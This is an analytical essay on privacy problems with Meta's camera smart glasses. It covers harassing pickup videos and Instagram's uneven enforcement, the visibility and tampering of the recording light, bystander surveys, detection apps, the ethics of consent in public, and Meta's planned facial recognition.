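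Some creators also earn money from their channels. The Next Web's *Instagram blocked the search terms. Its algorithm serves the videos anyway* reports that YouTube removed one channel from its revenue-sharing programme. Instagram's recommendation system can show a video to far more people than follow its creator. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider sought out and interacted with pickup videos, Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, showed her more and more of them until she saw almost nothing else. One reporter's feed, shaped by what she watched, can't establish what most people see, but it shows how a man with few followers might reach the people most likely to enjoy his video.

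Meta encourages people to use the glasses for this general style of video, though not for harassment. Its *AI glasses for social media* invites buyers to capture point-of-view videos and post them "effortlessly", without getting out a phone. This is as convenient for someone making a pickup video as for someone filming a bike ride. Meta also owns one of the main platforms where people post pickup videos.

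### Instagram's promise and what followed

Mosseri, Instagram's head, promised to remove harassing pickup videos in an Instagram Story in mid-July 2026. He said the company did not want people to film others "surreptitiously", harass them and post the results. The Next Web noted that Instagram would remove the videos under its existing rules on bullying and harassment, so the change was in how it planned to enforce them. According to Digital Trends' *Instagram is finally going after Ray-Ban Meta-wearing creeps*, the removals also covered pranks on cashiers and fast-food workers. The Next Web's *Meta is banning the 'pervert glasses' creeps from Instagram* reports that Instagram deactivated at least two pickup accounts, each with more than a million followers.

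Mosseri objected to secret filming combined with harassment, but he did not promise that Instagram would remove every video of someone who hadn't agreed to appear. If a woman laughs politely and the man filming her leaves, his clip might well stay up, even though she had no more choice about appearing in it than Zanjani did.

About a month later, Notopoulos found dozens of pickup videos still on Instagram, several of them from popular, verified accounts. She sent Meta a list of more than 20, and it removed nine. One creator had used the same line on several women, but Meta deleted only the video on her list. It deactivated an account with 174,000 followers, then restored it a day later when the owner appealed. Another large account had come back within days of the first removals. Meta called that a mistake and banned the account again after Business Insider asked about it. In August, 404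 Media easily found "pages and pages" of videos in which women either seemed unaware of the camera or repeatedly told the man to stop.

Meta responded that it had removed thousands of pieces of content and several large accounts, and had blocked searches for "rizz" and "cold approach". Gizmodo's *Instagram Is Still Drowned in Creepy Smart Glasses Content* acknowledged that no social network moderates perfectly. TikTok did little better, removing two of the four videos on Notopoulos's much shorter list.

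These figures don't measure what proportion of harassing videos Instagram catches. Notopoulos picked examples she thought broke the rules, so nine out of more than 20 is not a general success rate. Meta's figure of thousands is hard to interpret without a count of how many such videos people posted. The creator who reused his line is better evidence of how Meta enforces its rules, because Meta had already decided that one of his videos broke them and could easily have checked the rest of his account. Blocking search terms may also make the problem harder to measure, since researchers repeating the Sydney study could no longer use those terms to find videos.

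According to The Next Web, the digital criminologist Carolina Are, of the London School of Economics, complained to Business Insider that Meta blames users or enforcement errors and doesn't recognise "the systemic issues". She has a point about recommendations, because Instagram could stop promoting these videos even when it isn't sure enough to delete them. But deciding which ones to remove is difficult. Moderation systems look for obvious violations such as nudity or threats, whereas a pickup video can look like an ordinary conversation. Like the Sydney researchers, moderators may also be unable to tell a staged clip from a secretly filmed one.

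The person filmed can settle that question only after finding the video, and by then it may have a huge audience. In November, Tech Times UK's *A Woman Was Secretly Filmed at Work* (2026) reported that a customer wearing Meta's glasses had filmed Michelle De Jager at her job. The video drew nearly five million views, and she said the experience left her uncomfortable around customers.

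## Whether people can tell that they are being filmed

Many of the women in the pickup videos did not know they were being filmed, despite the recording light. If the light gives people fair warning, the men are abusing the product, but if it doesn't, the design itself makes covert filming easy.

The light on the glasses warns a bystander only if it is on while the camera is capturing, she can see it from where she is, she understands that it means a camera is recording, and she sees it early enough to turn away, object or leave. Even a light that nobody can disable doesn't warn someone who can't see it in the sun.

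Phones have no recording light, and people film secretly with those too, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ points out. But someone filming with a phone usually has to hold it up and aim it, while someone wearing camera glasses need only speak or touch the frame. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study of camera glasses in China, therefore rates phone filming as easy for bystanders to detect and filming with glasses as hard. A person can still film with a phone while pretending to text, but bystanders usually have a raised arm to notice, whereas with glasses they have to rely mostly on the light.

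### When the light is on

Meta says wearers cannot switch the light off. In June 2026, according to Politis' *Europe Sounds Alarm Over Smart Glasses*, the company said that the light comes on for photos and videos and that the glasses have technology to stop people covering it. Its first response to the Swedish investigation had made a broader promise, that the light comes on whenever the camera captures imagery.

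Hamburg's data protection authority carried out the best independent check. Its staff took apart a first-generation pair, monitored the companion app and tested the light. The authority published its report on 10 September, and the trade news site PPC Land (2026) describes the findings. On the first-generation glasses, the light flashes brightly for about a second when the wearer takes a photo, alternates between dim and bright during a video, and glows only dimly while the wearer uses the assistant. On the second generation, the investigators found that the light didn't come on at all when the wearer talked to Meta AI about the surroundings.

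That finding is hard to reconcile with Meta's earlier promise, because answering such questions normally requires a picture. Meta may not count this picture as a photo, since the wearer didn't ask to keep it, which would fit the company's narrower wording in June. Either way, the person in the picture gets no signal, even though a contractor in another country may later look at her.

In the Hamburg tests, the wake phrase worked almost only when the wearer spoke it, and the few false activations came from similar-sounding words such as "metamorphosis". Accidental pictures may therefore be rarer than UploadVR's account of the assistant suggests, at least on the older model. When they do happen, the light is the only possible warning, because the wearer doesn't know that the camera is on.

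Some wearers disable the light themselves, and others pay someone to do it. Sweezy (2026), in *Meta Smart Glasses Update Targets Privacy LED Tampering To Thwart Secret Recordings*, describes paid services that remove it. Pieuvre's *Les lunettes connectées protègent mal la vie privée, dénoncent des chercheurs* (2026) reports that researchers who analysed thousands of online posts about smart glasses also found groups of users sharing ways to turn the light off. Adverts and forum posts show that there is demand, but not how many altered pairs are in use. Even a small number could matter a lot, because people who pay to have the light disabled are presumably more likely than other wearers to film in secret.

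Meta responded in the summer with two updates that added to the existing safeguard against covering the light. In July, Meta said it was updating the second generation so that the camera would also shut off if the glasses detected that someone had tampered with or destroyed the light (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, in Fortune). The company announced this in a list of answers to people's privacy concerns (Moon, 2026, *Meta says it will disable the camera on its glasses*).

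The August update closed a gap in the older safeguard, which did not check the light throughout a recording and so let people film with it covered. Schenck (2026), in *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole*, harshly criticised how easy this had been. He reported on 27 August, almost three years after the camera went on sale, that the fix was still rolling out.

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of either update. The Hamburg investigators had found the gap that Meta closed in August, along with other weaknesses in the same safeguard, which is good outside evidence that the problem was real. But the dated steps in their technical work run from autumn 2025 to April 2026, before both updates. They also mainly examined the first-generation model, while Meta announced the July change for the second. A regulator could find out fairly cheaply whether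 the updates work by buying some altered pairs, updating them and trying to film. It would also need to check whether wearers can avoid the updates, since anyone who has paid to have the light disabled has a reason to try.

### Whether people see it

Irish officials doubted that the original, smaller recording light gave people enough warning. Meta and EssilorLuxottica responded by enlarging it and making it blink, according to PYMNTS, which cites Reuters. During a video, the first-generation light changes from dim to bright, while the second-generation light alternates between fully off and bright. The Hamburg investigators thought this higher contrast made the newer light somewhat easier to see.

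They nevertheless found the light on both generations essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. It worked only for people standing close to the wearer and looking directly at the frame. *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe* (Carey, 2026) reports that Thomas Fuchs, who heads the authority, had already told the German broadcaster ARD that the light was too faint to see reliably in normal daylight. People notice a light by its contrast with its surroundings, so a small LED that is obvious in a dim bar can be invisible on a sunlit frame.

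These tests are stronger evidence than any survey about the light, because they don't depend on what people remember or imagine. But PPC Land gives no distances or light levels, so it isn't clear how many metres "close" covers. The testers also knew about the light and were looking for it, unlike passers-by, so the tests may overstate how noticeable it is.

A brighter LED would not help everyone. *Mind the Gap* points out that people miss lights when they are distracted or facing away. Blind people, many of whom use and value the glasses themselves, have no chance of noticing the light when another wearer records them. *If sighted people know, I should be able to know* (2022), a study of how people with visual impairments feel about cameras around them, argues that any warning system must first tell them, in a form they can perceive, that a camera is working.

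### Whether people know what it means

Someone who sees a white light on a pair of glasses still has to work out what it is for. The most often quoted figures come from a survey in Germany by HateAid, an organisation that supports people facing abuse online. It found that 61% of respondents did not correctly recognise the light as a recording signal, and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. At most 35% could therefore do both, and distance, sunlight or distraction could reduce that share further.

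HateAid (2026) is not a neutral party, since it announced a criminal complaint against Meta in August and wants Germany to ban sales of the glasses, or at least to require cameras that stand out, for example through colour-coding. That is no reason to dismiss its figures, but recognising a light in a survey differs from recognising one on a stranger's face, because a respondent has time to think and knows that the question is about a signal. On the other hand, a man behaving oddly in front of someone gives her clues that a questionnaire can't.

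Wang and colleagues surveyed 293 people as bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers in mainland China. Only 41.3% of the bystanders and 35.3% of the wearers considered LED indicators sufficient. Among the bystanders, 41.6% said the lights were too small and easy to overlook, 41.3% said wearers could block them on purpose, 38.6% said they couldn't be seen in bright surroundings, and 37.5% said they meant nothing to people who didn't know the product.

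The wearers were no more satisfied than the bystanders, which is striking because they have more reason to defend the device. But both groups were only giving opinions, and neither had to spot the light. Before answering, everyone saw photographs that showed where the light was, with an explanation of what it meant. This may well have made the light seem clearer than it is, and people who have just learned what a signal means can't easily judge whether a stranger would understand it. More than 80% of the participants also had a degree, and the researchers recruited the bystanders through university mailing lists.

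Even the people who called the light sufficient mostly wanted something more. When asked which other signals they would like, only 6.1% of bystanders and 18.5% of wearers said that the light was enough by itself. Quoting the 41.3% as the share of bystanders who are content with the current design would therefore be misleading.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published a sociologist's study in October at the suggestion of France's CNIL. For the study, *The connected gaze*, Bruna (2026) interviewed 22 people, seven of whom used smart glasses, between March and August 2026. Interviewees talked a lot about how the glasses signal that they are recording. Bruna found that people's understanding of the devices was "profoundly unequal", and that this gives the person observing power over the person observed.

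Bruna recruited most of the users from online groups devoted to the glasses, but deliberately included rural people and people with less education or cultural confidence among the non-users. The study is therefore useful for understanding who is likely to misread a signal, though 22 interviews can't show how common misreading is. The interviewees took "connected glasses" to mean almost exclusively Meta's Ray-Bans, so even people who have learned to watch for a light on a Ray-Ban may pay no attention to another company's frames.

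The researchers in Pieuvre's report, who studied online posts, also concluded that the public does not understand the signal well. They called it dysfunctional to make the people on camera responsible for protecting their own privacy. *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October the EDPB took the view that current indicators leave many bystanders unaware that they are being filmed.

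These studies used different methods and mostly agree, so the light is unlikely to give adequate notice in general. None of them put an unsuspecting person opposite a wearer who was recording and asked her afterwards what she had noticed. The pickup videos can't fill that gap, because they probably over-represent the women who missed the light.

### Whether the warning comes in time

The light comes on at the same time as the camera, so however bright it is, it can't warn people before recording starts. A person who sees the flash for a photo is already in the photo. During a video, she can turn away to keep her face out of the rest, but the wearer still has the footage he has already recorded.

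Bystanders in the Chinese survey said they would use that chance. Depending on the setting, between 52% and 80% expected to avoid the camera, and 26% to 51% said they would ask the wearer to stop. In most settings, fewer than 16% would accept being filmed, but 35% would in a work meeting, perhaps because objecting to a colleague is risky. These answers assume that people notice the filming. People also tend to be bolder in a questionnaire than in front of a stranger. Someone who sees the light and stays hasn't necessarily agreed to be filmed.

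Between 31% and 39% would ask the wearer to delete the recording, which is the main option left to people who notice too late. Fortune mentions a joke about singing Disney songs, presumably so that a platform would remove the video for breach of copyright, though the wearer would still have the copy on their phone.

Researchers were looking for better signals long before Meta's glasses went on sale. In 2018 Marion Koelle and colleagues published *Beyond LED Status Lights*, on how body-worn cameras should notify bystanders. *PrivacEye* (2018) tried a head-mounted camera with an opaque shutter that was open when the camera was active and closed when it was not. People could understand the shutter without having learned what a light meant. It was also much harder to fake, because a closed shutter blocks the camera's view, while a camera can still record with its LED off.

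The shutter would have solved the problem of people not knowing what the signal means, and much of the problem of tampering. It would have helped less with visibility, since a tiny shutter is also hard to see from across a street. It would not have given people earlier warning unless the wearer had to open it some time before filming.

In the Chinese survey the most popular addition was a sound, which 71.7% of bystanders and 58.6% of wearers wanted. People can hear a sound while looking elsewhere, and so can most blind people, but it is easy to miss on a busy road and irritating in a library. Wang and colleagues then interviewed ten pairs, each made up of a researcher or designer and an experienced user, and found throughout that signals that inform bystanders also disrupt whatever is going on.

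Wearers preferred spoken notice, which nearly 60% of them chose, compared with 34.5% of bystanders. A wearer who says "I'm about to film, is that all right?" meets every condition for notice, including the one about time, and needs no technology. But bystanders were right to be less keen on it, because it depends entirely on the wearer, and the man most likely to harass someone is the least likely to ask. Spoken notice from a man making a pickup video is not reliable, and the EDPB says its chair, Anu Talus, wants signals that are "reliable, hard to ignore, and always up to date".

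### Three metres away in sunlight

Suppose a woman is sitting outside a café at noon, and a man wearing second-generation glasses stops three metres away and starts filming a video. His glasses are unaltered, so their light blinks between off and bright. If he had asked Meta AI about the café instead, the Hamburg findings suggest that no light would have come on. If he had paid someone to disable the light, she would be relying on Meta's July update to stop the camera.

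She probably can't see the light. She is outdoors in direct sun, where the investigators found it essentially invisible, and she is three metres from him, which most people wouldn't call close. She would also have to look straight at his glasses, which people seldom do with a stranger who hasn't spoken to them. Her chances improve if he steps into the shade and comes nearer.

A woman who notices the light flicker may mistake it for a reflection, since sunglasses glint in the sun anyway. Going by HateAid's survey, she probably can't tell smart glasses from ordinary ones, in which case she has no particular reason to think of a camera.

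A woman who has read about "pervert glasses" may realise at once that a man is filming her. By then he has been filming for a few seconds and has recorded her face, but it still helps if she turns away, leaves or tells him to stop. If he was taking a photo, the recording light flashed for about a second, and it is too late for any of these to keep her out of the picture.

The example shows the limits of Meta's two summer updates. Both are meant to ensure that the light is on, and in this case it was on from the start. If she goes unwarned, the most likely reason is that she can't see the light, and neither update was designed to make it brighter.

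### Apps that look for the glasses

Some people no longer rely on the light and instead use phone apps, such as Nearby Glasses and Zuckoff, that try to detect smart glasses by their radio signals. Yves Jeanrenaud, a sociology professor at Osnabrück University of Applied Sciences and a hobbyist programmer, made Nearby Glasses, which is free. *New App Detects the Radio Fingerprint of Smart Glasses* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as saying that "covert recording is a lot about power".

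Smart glasses connect to a phone over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. Bluetooth devices send out brief messages so other equipment can find them, and these messages can include a number that the Bluetooth industry body has assigned to the manufacturer. The app Nearby Glasses scans for numbers belonging to companies that make smart glasses, such as Luxottica, and alerts its user when it detects one. Its range is about 10 to 15 metres outdoors and 3 to 10 metres in an indoor crowd. The app can't show who is wearing the glasses, so the user has to look around and work that out.

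The false alarms happen because the number identifies a company rather than a product. Meta also makes virtual reality headsets, so a neighbour playing a game on one at home could set off an alert. Ignoring companies that make many other devices would reduce these errors, but would also mean missing their glasses.

Misses are more serious for someone who trusts the app, because the absence of an alert is only weak evidence that nobody nearby is wearing a camera. The app can't recognise devices from a manufacturer whose number is not on its list, or detect a camera that records without using Bluetooth. Many Bluetooth devices also broadcast less, or stop, once they have connected to a phone, which is how people normally use smart glasses. Human bodies absorb some of the signal too, which probably helps explain the shorter range in crowds.

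An alert that correctly identifies smart glasses doesn't show that they are recording, because the manufacturer's number is the same whether the wearer is filming, taking a call or listening to music. Most wearers presumably spend far more time with the camera off than on. If a hypothetical wearer had the glasses on for eight hours and filmed for ten minutes, an alert at a random moment would coincide with filming about one time in 48. When a parent accused The Economist's correspondent of filming a play, his glasses had no power and probably would not have set off the app.

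The app could still help the woman outside the café. Three metres is well within its range, sunlight doesn't affect it, and it might alert her before the man starts filming, which the recording light cannot do. But she would learn only that smart glasses may be nearby. To find out whether he is filming her, she would have to see a light that is almost invisible at noon, or ask him, and he might not answer honestly.

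## Consent in public places and what facial recognition would add

The man outside the café might honestly tell the woman that he is filming her and doesn't need her permission because she is in a public place. Many people who would never make a pickup video agree with him. They argue that people accept being seen when they go out in public, and that the glasses are just one more camera among phones and CCTV, so filming with them does bystanders no new wrong. This is a moral argument rather than a legal one, since he can obey the law and still treat her badly.

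### Seeing someone and keeping a recording

Strangers can look at anyone in public, and some photographers think that is nearly enough to justify taking a picture. Brian X. Chen of the New York Times took 200 photos and videos with Meta's glasses on trains, on hiking trails and in parks, and nobody looked at the light or confronted him. Pixel Envy's *Meta’s Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces, Not in Public* replies that this proves little, because its writer has taken thousands of photos in public, many with a conspicuous camera, and people didn't notice that either. On this view, the glasses are a problem in places like locker rooms, where people are guarded.

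The comparison is fair, and most people in the background of a holiday photo are never harmed. But someone who doesn't notice a camera might have objected if she had. The premise is also only about seeing people, and Chen and the photographer were both recording them.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, explain why that matters with the idea of obscurity. *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (Hartzog and Selinger, 2015) defines obscurity through "transaction costs", the effort it takes to find or understand information. Information doesn't have to be secret to be fairly safe, because finding it may take more effort than it is worth. They focus on government surveillance but also discuss "creeper" photos taken in public, where they say the worry is that even a single photo can preserve a moment people would otherwise have forgotten.

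Suppose forty people see the woman at the café, and most have forgotten her by one o'clock. Anyone who wanted to know a week later what she wore and whom she met would have to find those people and hope they remembered. The man with the video can just watch it, and if he posts it, so can everyone else. The video shows only what forty strangers could already see, but it removes the protection that their forgetting gave her. In *Why You Can No Longer Get Lost in the Crowd*, Hartzog and Selinger (2019) call the idea of a clear line between public and private a "dangerous illusion", because people share most of what they do with some others but not with everyone.

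The best reply is that obscurity also shelters people who deserve exposure. In 2010 a Seattle police officer punched a suspect in the face at a busy junction. A rule that protected everyone's fleeting moments in public would have protected the officer's too. Hartzog and Selinger don't claim otherwise. They call obscurity a "fundamentally descriptive" concept, so it can explain what a recording takes away from someone, but showing that the loss is wrong requires a further argument.

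### Whether going out means agreeing

The claim that people accept exposure by going out has a long history in American courts. In 1994 an Ohio appeals court wrote, in a passage that Hartzog and Selinger quote, that some young women "had no right of privacy at a public beach" and had probably expected people to observe them in their bikinis. They surely did expect it, but expecting something isn't the same as agreeing to it. A commuter who expects pickpockets on the train hasn't agreed to lose her wallet. The court was also writing about observation, and a woman who expects people to look at her may not expect them to film her. Most people can't avoid going out, so treating it as agreement leaves them little choice.

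Defenders of the glasses can rightly argue that public life depends on tacit acceptance, since nobody could photograph a cathedral if every passer-by had to give written consent first. It is harder to say what people can reasonably assume a stranger has accepted.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) that people have adequate privacy when information about them moves according to the norms of the setting it came from. Norms of appropriateness govern what people may reveal or ask in that setting. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a medical appointment, where it is appropriate to discuss one's physical condition but not one's salary. Norms of distribution govern where the information may go afterwards. For instance, a doctor may pass a test result to a specialist but not to the patient's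 employer.

Nissenbaum applies this to streets and beaches as well as doctors' surgeries. Zimmer quotes her as saying that there are "no arenas of life not governed by norms of information flow". Public places have their own norms, even if nobody has written them down. When a man asked Zanjani, one of the women in the pickup videos, for her attention, it was appropriate for her to tell him that she had a boyfriend. But she was answering one stranger, and he broke a norm of distribution by passing her answer to an audience. On this account, he wronged her even though the conversation was neither secret nor in a private place.

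*The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique of the theory, reports that a review of scientists who discuss it found "no dissenters". But the theory has an obvious difficulty because norms change. If half the people in a café wore cameras, filming strangers might become normal there, and a theory based on existing norms would seem to offer no grounds for objecting. People also disagree about what the norms are now.

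Part of the answer depends on how a new norm came about. If people stopped objecting because they couldn't see the cameras, or because objecting was hopeless, their silence is poor evidence of acceptance. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), which Hartzog wrote with colleagues, describes how surveillance becomes normal through small intrusions, each too minor to provoke much resistance. A new norm should also serve the purpose of the setting. It's hard to see how conversations between strangers would improve if each person had to assume that others would watch or listen.

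### One more camera among phones and CCTV

Meta relies heavily on the comparison with phones. When 404 Media asked the company about the men who filmed massage-parlour workers, a spokesperson asked whether it would have been a story "had they used the new iPhone". 404 Media's *What's the Difference Between AI Glasses and an iPhone?* considers the comparison seriously before rejecting it. Meta could argue that its glasses are more respectful of bystanders than a phone is, since the iPhone has no recording light.

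404 Media's answer begins with the raised arm that gives a phone user away. Meta built the glasses to make that gesture unnecessary.

In *Think Twice Before Buying or Using Meta’s Ray-Bans*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Klosowski (2026) adds that glasses make it much easier to record all the time. Someone who does so may film a stranger typing a passcode in a coffee shop or the bank details of the person ahead at a cash machine, or may forget to stop before going into a bathroom. Good intentions don't prevent these accidents. We don't know how many wearers record for long stretches, and the glasses differ less from a phone for those who film a few short clips.

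In Katie Couric Media's interview *Why Meta Glasses — AKA "Pervert Glasses" — Should Give You Pause*, Hartzog also says that the small effort of taking out a phone and pointing it "keeps people from filming all the time". The gesture therefore restrains the person with the camera as well as warning everyone else. This applies the argument about transaction costs to making a recording instead of finding one. Hartzog predicts that if a harmful practice becomes easier, people who want to do it will do "a lot more of it". That is plausible, though nobody has measured how much covert filming the glasses have added.

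A defender of the glasses can still fairly reply that some people film secretly with phones, and that they wrong the people they film just as much. A wearer who announces that he is filming, and stops if anyone objects, does nothing worse than a tourist with a phone. So the objection applies to hidden recording and to a design that makes it easy, not to everyone who uses the camera.

CCTV is a harder comparison for critics, because it records far more people than any wearer could, for far longer. Someone who accepts the camera above a café door but is furious at a man filming with smart glasses beneath it should be able to explain why. One difference is that the café's camera stays in one place and has an owner who can be asked about it. A larger difference is that the café usually keeps its footage in case of a theft and has little reason to publish it, while a man making a pickup video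 films a woman in order to publish it. Nissenbaum's 2004 article also lists CCTV among the everyday practices about which people's intuitions remain unsettled, so it isn't an agreed standard for judging the glasses.

Meta puts the responsibility on wearers, as it did over the Delhi protest video. Its spokesman Tracy Clayton told the BBC, in a statement carried by The Next Web (2026), that "the onus is ultimately on individual people" not to exploit the technology. A wearer who harasses someone is to blame, but that doesn't clear Meta, because only Meta can change how visible the camera is.

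Men harassed and secretly photographed women long before 2023, and most of what appears in the pickup videos is an old wrong that has become easier. But new technology can also create new wrongs, so the conclusion that the glasses do no new wrong is only half right. Selinger and Hartzog's *Obscurity and Privacy* (2016) distinguishes between new breaches of etiquette, new privacy interests and new privacy harms. Using "creepy" both for wearing a camera to a friend's dinner, which may be only a breach of etiquette, and for a video that shows a million people where a woman works hides the fact that the video is a harm and much worse.

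### What a bystander would have to agree to

Consent means little unless the person giving it knows what she is agreeing to and can refuse without penalty. She must also be capable of making the decision, and she must make it beforehand. Ideally, she can change her mind later. By these standards, neither a woman who doesn't notice the recording light nor a cashier who sees it but can't leave the till has consented to being recorded.

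She also has to agree to each thing that happens, and camera glasses can involve several. By sitting outside a café, she accepts that people will see her. If the man asks to film her and she says yes, she accepts that he will have a recording. She may have assumed it was only for him, so he needs to ask again before he publishes it and tell her roughly who will watch. None of this covers using the recording to train an AI system, which may not have occurred to either of them. People can also agree to one use and refuse another. A friend may be delighted to appear in a birthday video and still not want it online.

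Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) separates "active capture", in which the wearer takes a photo or video to keep, from "AI features", in which the assistant uses the camera to answer a question. The paper says that bystanders may want to know about a photo of a restaurant because the wearer might share it, but that a wearer who asks for a translation of the menu does not intend to keep or share a picture. The glasses' light therefore stays off for AI features, and Meta promises other protections, such as removing key identifying information.

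This explains the difference that the Hamburg investigators found between the two generations, since the older model is designed to keep its light on whenever the camera is in use. The paper also shows that Meta had announced the exception eight months before it assured the Swedish newspapers that the light always comes on. The paper gives a respectable reason for the exception. If the light blinked through every conversation with the assistant, people might stop noticing it and miss its warning about photos and videos that wearers keep.

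But the paper assumes that a bystander cares only about what the wearer intends. A woman at the next table might well mind a contractor looking at her picture more than she would mind being in a holiday snap, and the wearer can't consent to the contractor's review on her behalf. CNIL, which in June published a compendium of G7 privacy authorities' positions, notes that the wearer didn't take the picture to improve an AI model, so a company needs separate grounds to use it for that. The compendium also concedes that getting consent from people in the background can be practically impossible.

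Asking everyone is also unrealistic because bystanders have little time to understand what they would be agreeing to. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) rejects the practice of telling people about data collection and treating their agreement as permission. She argues that its basic flaw is assuming people can understand everything relevant when they choose. She was writing about websites, where people at least have time to read, whereas a bystander on the street has a few seconds. Hartzog asks whether he is supposed to have "a verbal altercation" with every person who films him when he leaves the house.

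Consent is essential when a wearer singles someone out, but it can't be the only test because a wearer can't practically get it from forty people who happen to be in view. Wearers also need rules for crowds that they follow without anyone having to ask. So far, regulators have mostly relied on wearers' manners. Roccia reports in *A view from Brussels* that French and Norwegian authorities largely advise wearers to tell people when they are recording and to avoid filming intimate situations, which she calls "not the most reassuring approach".

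### What café customers said in 2014

When Google Glass was new, Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno ran 12 sessions in cafés and interviewed 31 people near a wearer about these issues for *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (2014). Their interviews have an advantage over most surveys because the customers were reacting to a device in the same room instead of imagining one.

Denning and colleagues found that interviewees' reactions were mainly indifferent or negative. Those who thought the glasses made a difference pointed to how subtle they were and how easily they could record. People named bathrooms and other people's homes as unsuitable places for filming. They also said it depended on whether the wearer looked normal or looked like a pervert. A few mentioned people for whom exposure could be dangerous, such as a foster child or a person in protective custody. Interviewees were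 also interested in being asked for permission first.

Interviews with thirty-one café customers can't show how common each opinion is, and the customers were talking about a device that looked much stranger than Ray-Bans. Still, many of them didn't mind, which counts against the idea that filming in a café breaks a norm everyone shares. But the others had no way to opt out, and a wearer can't tell by looking who minds. Judging the wearer by appearance is also unreliable, since a harmless man may look odd and a man who secretly films women has good reason to look normal.

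### Five hard cases

A tourist films a walk down a market street in Lisbon with his smart glasses and posts the video. He publishes the faces of perhaps a hundred people without asking them. Few would call this wrong, because people film markets all the time and the passers-by are only part of the scene. If he follows one woman for twenty seconds, she becomes the subject, and he should ask her. He should also take the video down or blur a face if someone in it objects, since he can't know who in the crowd is hiding from a violent husband.

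A blind woman might ask her glasses what a sign says while a man is standing beside it. She can't see that he is in the picture, so she can't ask for his consent. She does nothing wrong, since sighted people read signs without anyone's permission. But what Meta does with the picture afterwards is still open to objection. The company could delete the picture after answering her question. Her need to read the sign justifies taking the picture, but not showing the man to a contractor or training a model on him.

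Suppose a father wears the glasses to film his daughter's first length at a swimming pool. Small children can't give valid consent, and he can consent for his daughter but not for the child in the next lane. The argument that people may be filmed wherever they can be seen ignores this and would permit almost anything at the pool. If he used a phone, other parents could see him filming and ask him to point it elsewhere. Glasses take that chance away, and even if his intentions are innocent, the other parents can't know that. He should use a phone or tell people what he is doing. Posting the video with other people's children in it would be much harder to defend.

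Requiring consent would be a mistake when a protester films police officers making an arrest, because an officer could then veto the evidence of his own misconduct. Police use force on the public's behalf, and the public has a strong interest in seeing how they do it. That reasoning doesn't apply to filming other demonstrators. EFF advises people who upload protest footage to consider blurring strangers, some of whom may stay away from protests if they fear that the government will see their faces. The protester could give a lawyer the full recording and post a blurred copy. An officer who films a demonstrator can't use the same argument, because he isn't holding power to account. 404 Media reports that US border agents have worn Meta's glasses during immigration raids.

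The last case is a friendly chat that a man films for his followers. The woman agreed only to talk to him. Even if he is charming and the video flatters her, he let her think she was speaking to one person. If he hid the camera because he expected her to refuse, he knew he was acting against her wishes. She may see the clip afterwards and be happy for him to post it, in which case she has consented to publication. She can't consent retrospectively to the filming, although she may forgive it.

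The acceptable recordings differ from the others in whom the wearer singles out, why, and who receives the pictures. Visibility alone doesn't distinguish them, because in all five cases anyone present could have seen the people on camera.

### When a camera can name a stranger

In these cases, the people in view were mostly strangers to the wearer and remained so. The argument that going out means accepting exposure depends on this anonymity, although its defenders seldom mention it. Being seen does little harm largely because the people who see you don't know who you are. A man at the next table can look at a woman's face all through lunch without learning her name, where she works or where she lives.

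Facial recognition software matches a face to a stored identity, so it could let someone wearing the glasses identify a stranger. Hartzog and Selinger noted in 2015 that hiding your face in public or changing it is impractical, and that biometrics make faces searchable. A woman can refuse to tell a man her name, as many women in pickup videos would presumably like to, but refusing wouldn't protect her if he could get her name through his glasses.

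In 2024 two Harvard students identified strangers in Boston by combining Ray-Ban Meta glasses with PimEyes, a face-search service, according to MacRumors (2026). 404 Media reports that hobbyists have since modified the glasses to add facial recognition. A decision by Meta not to offer the feature therefore wouldn't stop a determined person from building it. But building it takes some skill, so far fewer people would have it than if it came with the glasses.

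A patient stalker can already photograph a woman and search for her face later, but this takes effort. He has to get the photo, go home and decide to search. With facial recognition in the glasses, he could skip those steps and learn her name on a whim while she was still in front of him.

In his interview, Hartzog calls for an outright ban. He fears that people who jaywalk or dance awkwardly in a nightclub will find that someone has permanently tagged them, and that everyone will conform to avoid it. William Simon, writing in Boston Review about surveillance more generally, is sceptical of this kind of argument. He points out that the pressure of being watched is part of how people learn to behave, and that it can be benign. A man might harass fewer women if he thought they could identify him. But with the glasses, he could identify the women he met, and most of them would have no such device.

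Another danger is that facial recognition could misidentify people. In a letter to Meta, Senator Markey's office (2026) estimates that a wearer could scan thousands of faces in a day. If the software compared 2,000 strangers a day with its stored faces and wrongly matched one in a thousand, it would give the wearer two wrong names a day, and the wearer would have no easy way to tell which names were wrong.

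### What Meta planned and what researchers found in its app

Meta previously used facial recognition on Facebook to identify people in photos automatically. It ended the practice in 2021 and deleted more than a billion stored face templates, according to Digital Trends' coverage of the new plans. The company had also paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over the feature under an Illinois biometrics law.

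In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was preparing a facial recognition feature for its glasses, called Name Tag internally. According to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026), engineers had considered two versions. One would recognise only people the wearer was already connected to on Meta's platforms. The other, according to MacRumors, would also cover people the wearer may not know if they have a public account on a service such as Instagram. Neither was meant to identify just anyone. Meta told the Times that it was "still thinking through options" and would take a thoughtful approach before releasing anything.

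The two versions would affect bystanders very differently. A friend who sees a wearer across the room probably expects to be recognised anyway. A woman with a public Instagram account lets anyone who looks up her page see her photos, but that doesn't mean she has agreed to let a man on a train use her face to find the page. In Nissenbaum's terms, the information would flow in the opposite direction from the one she chose.

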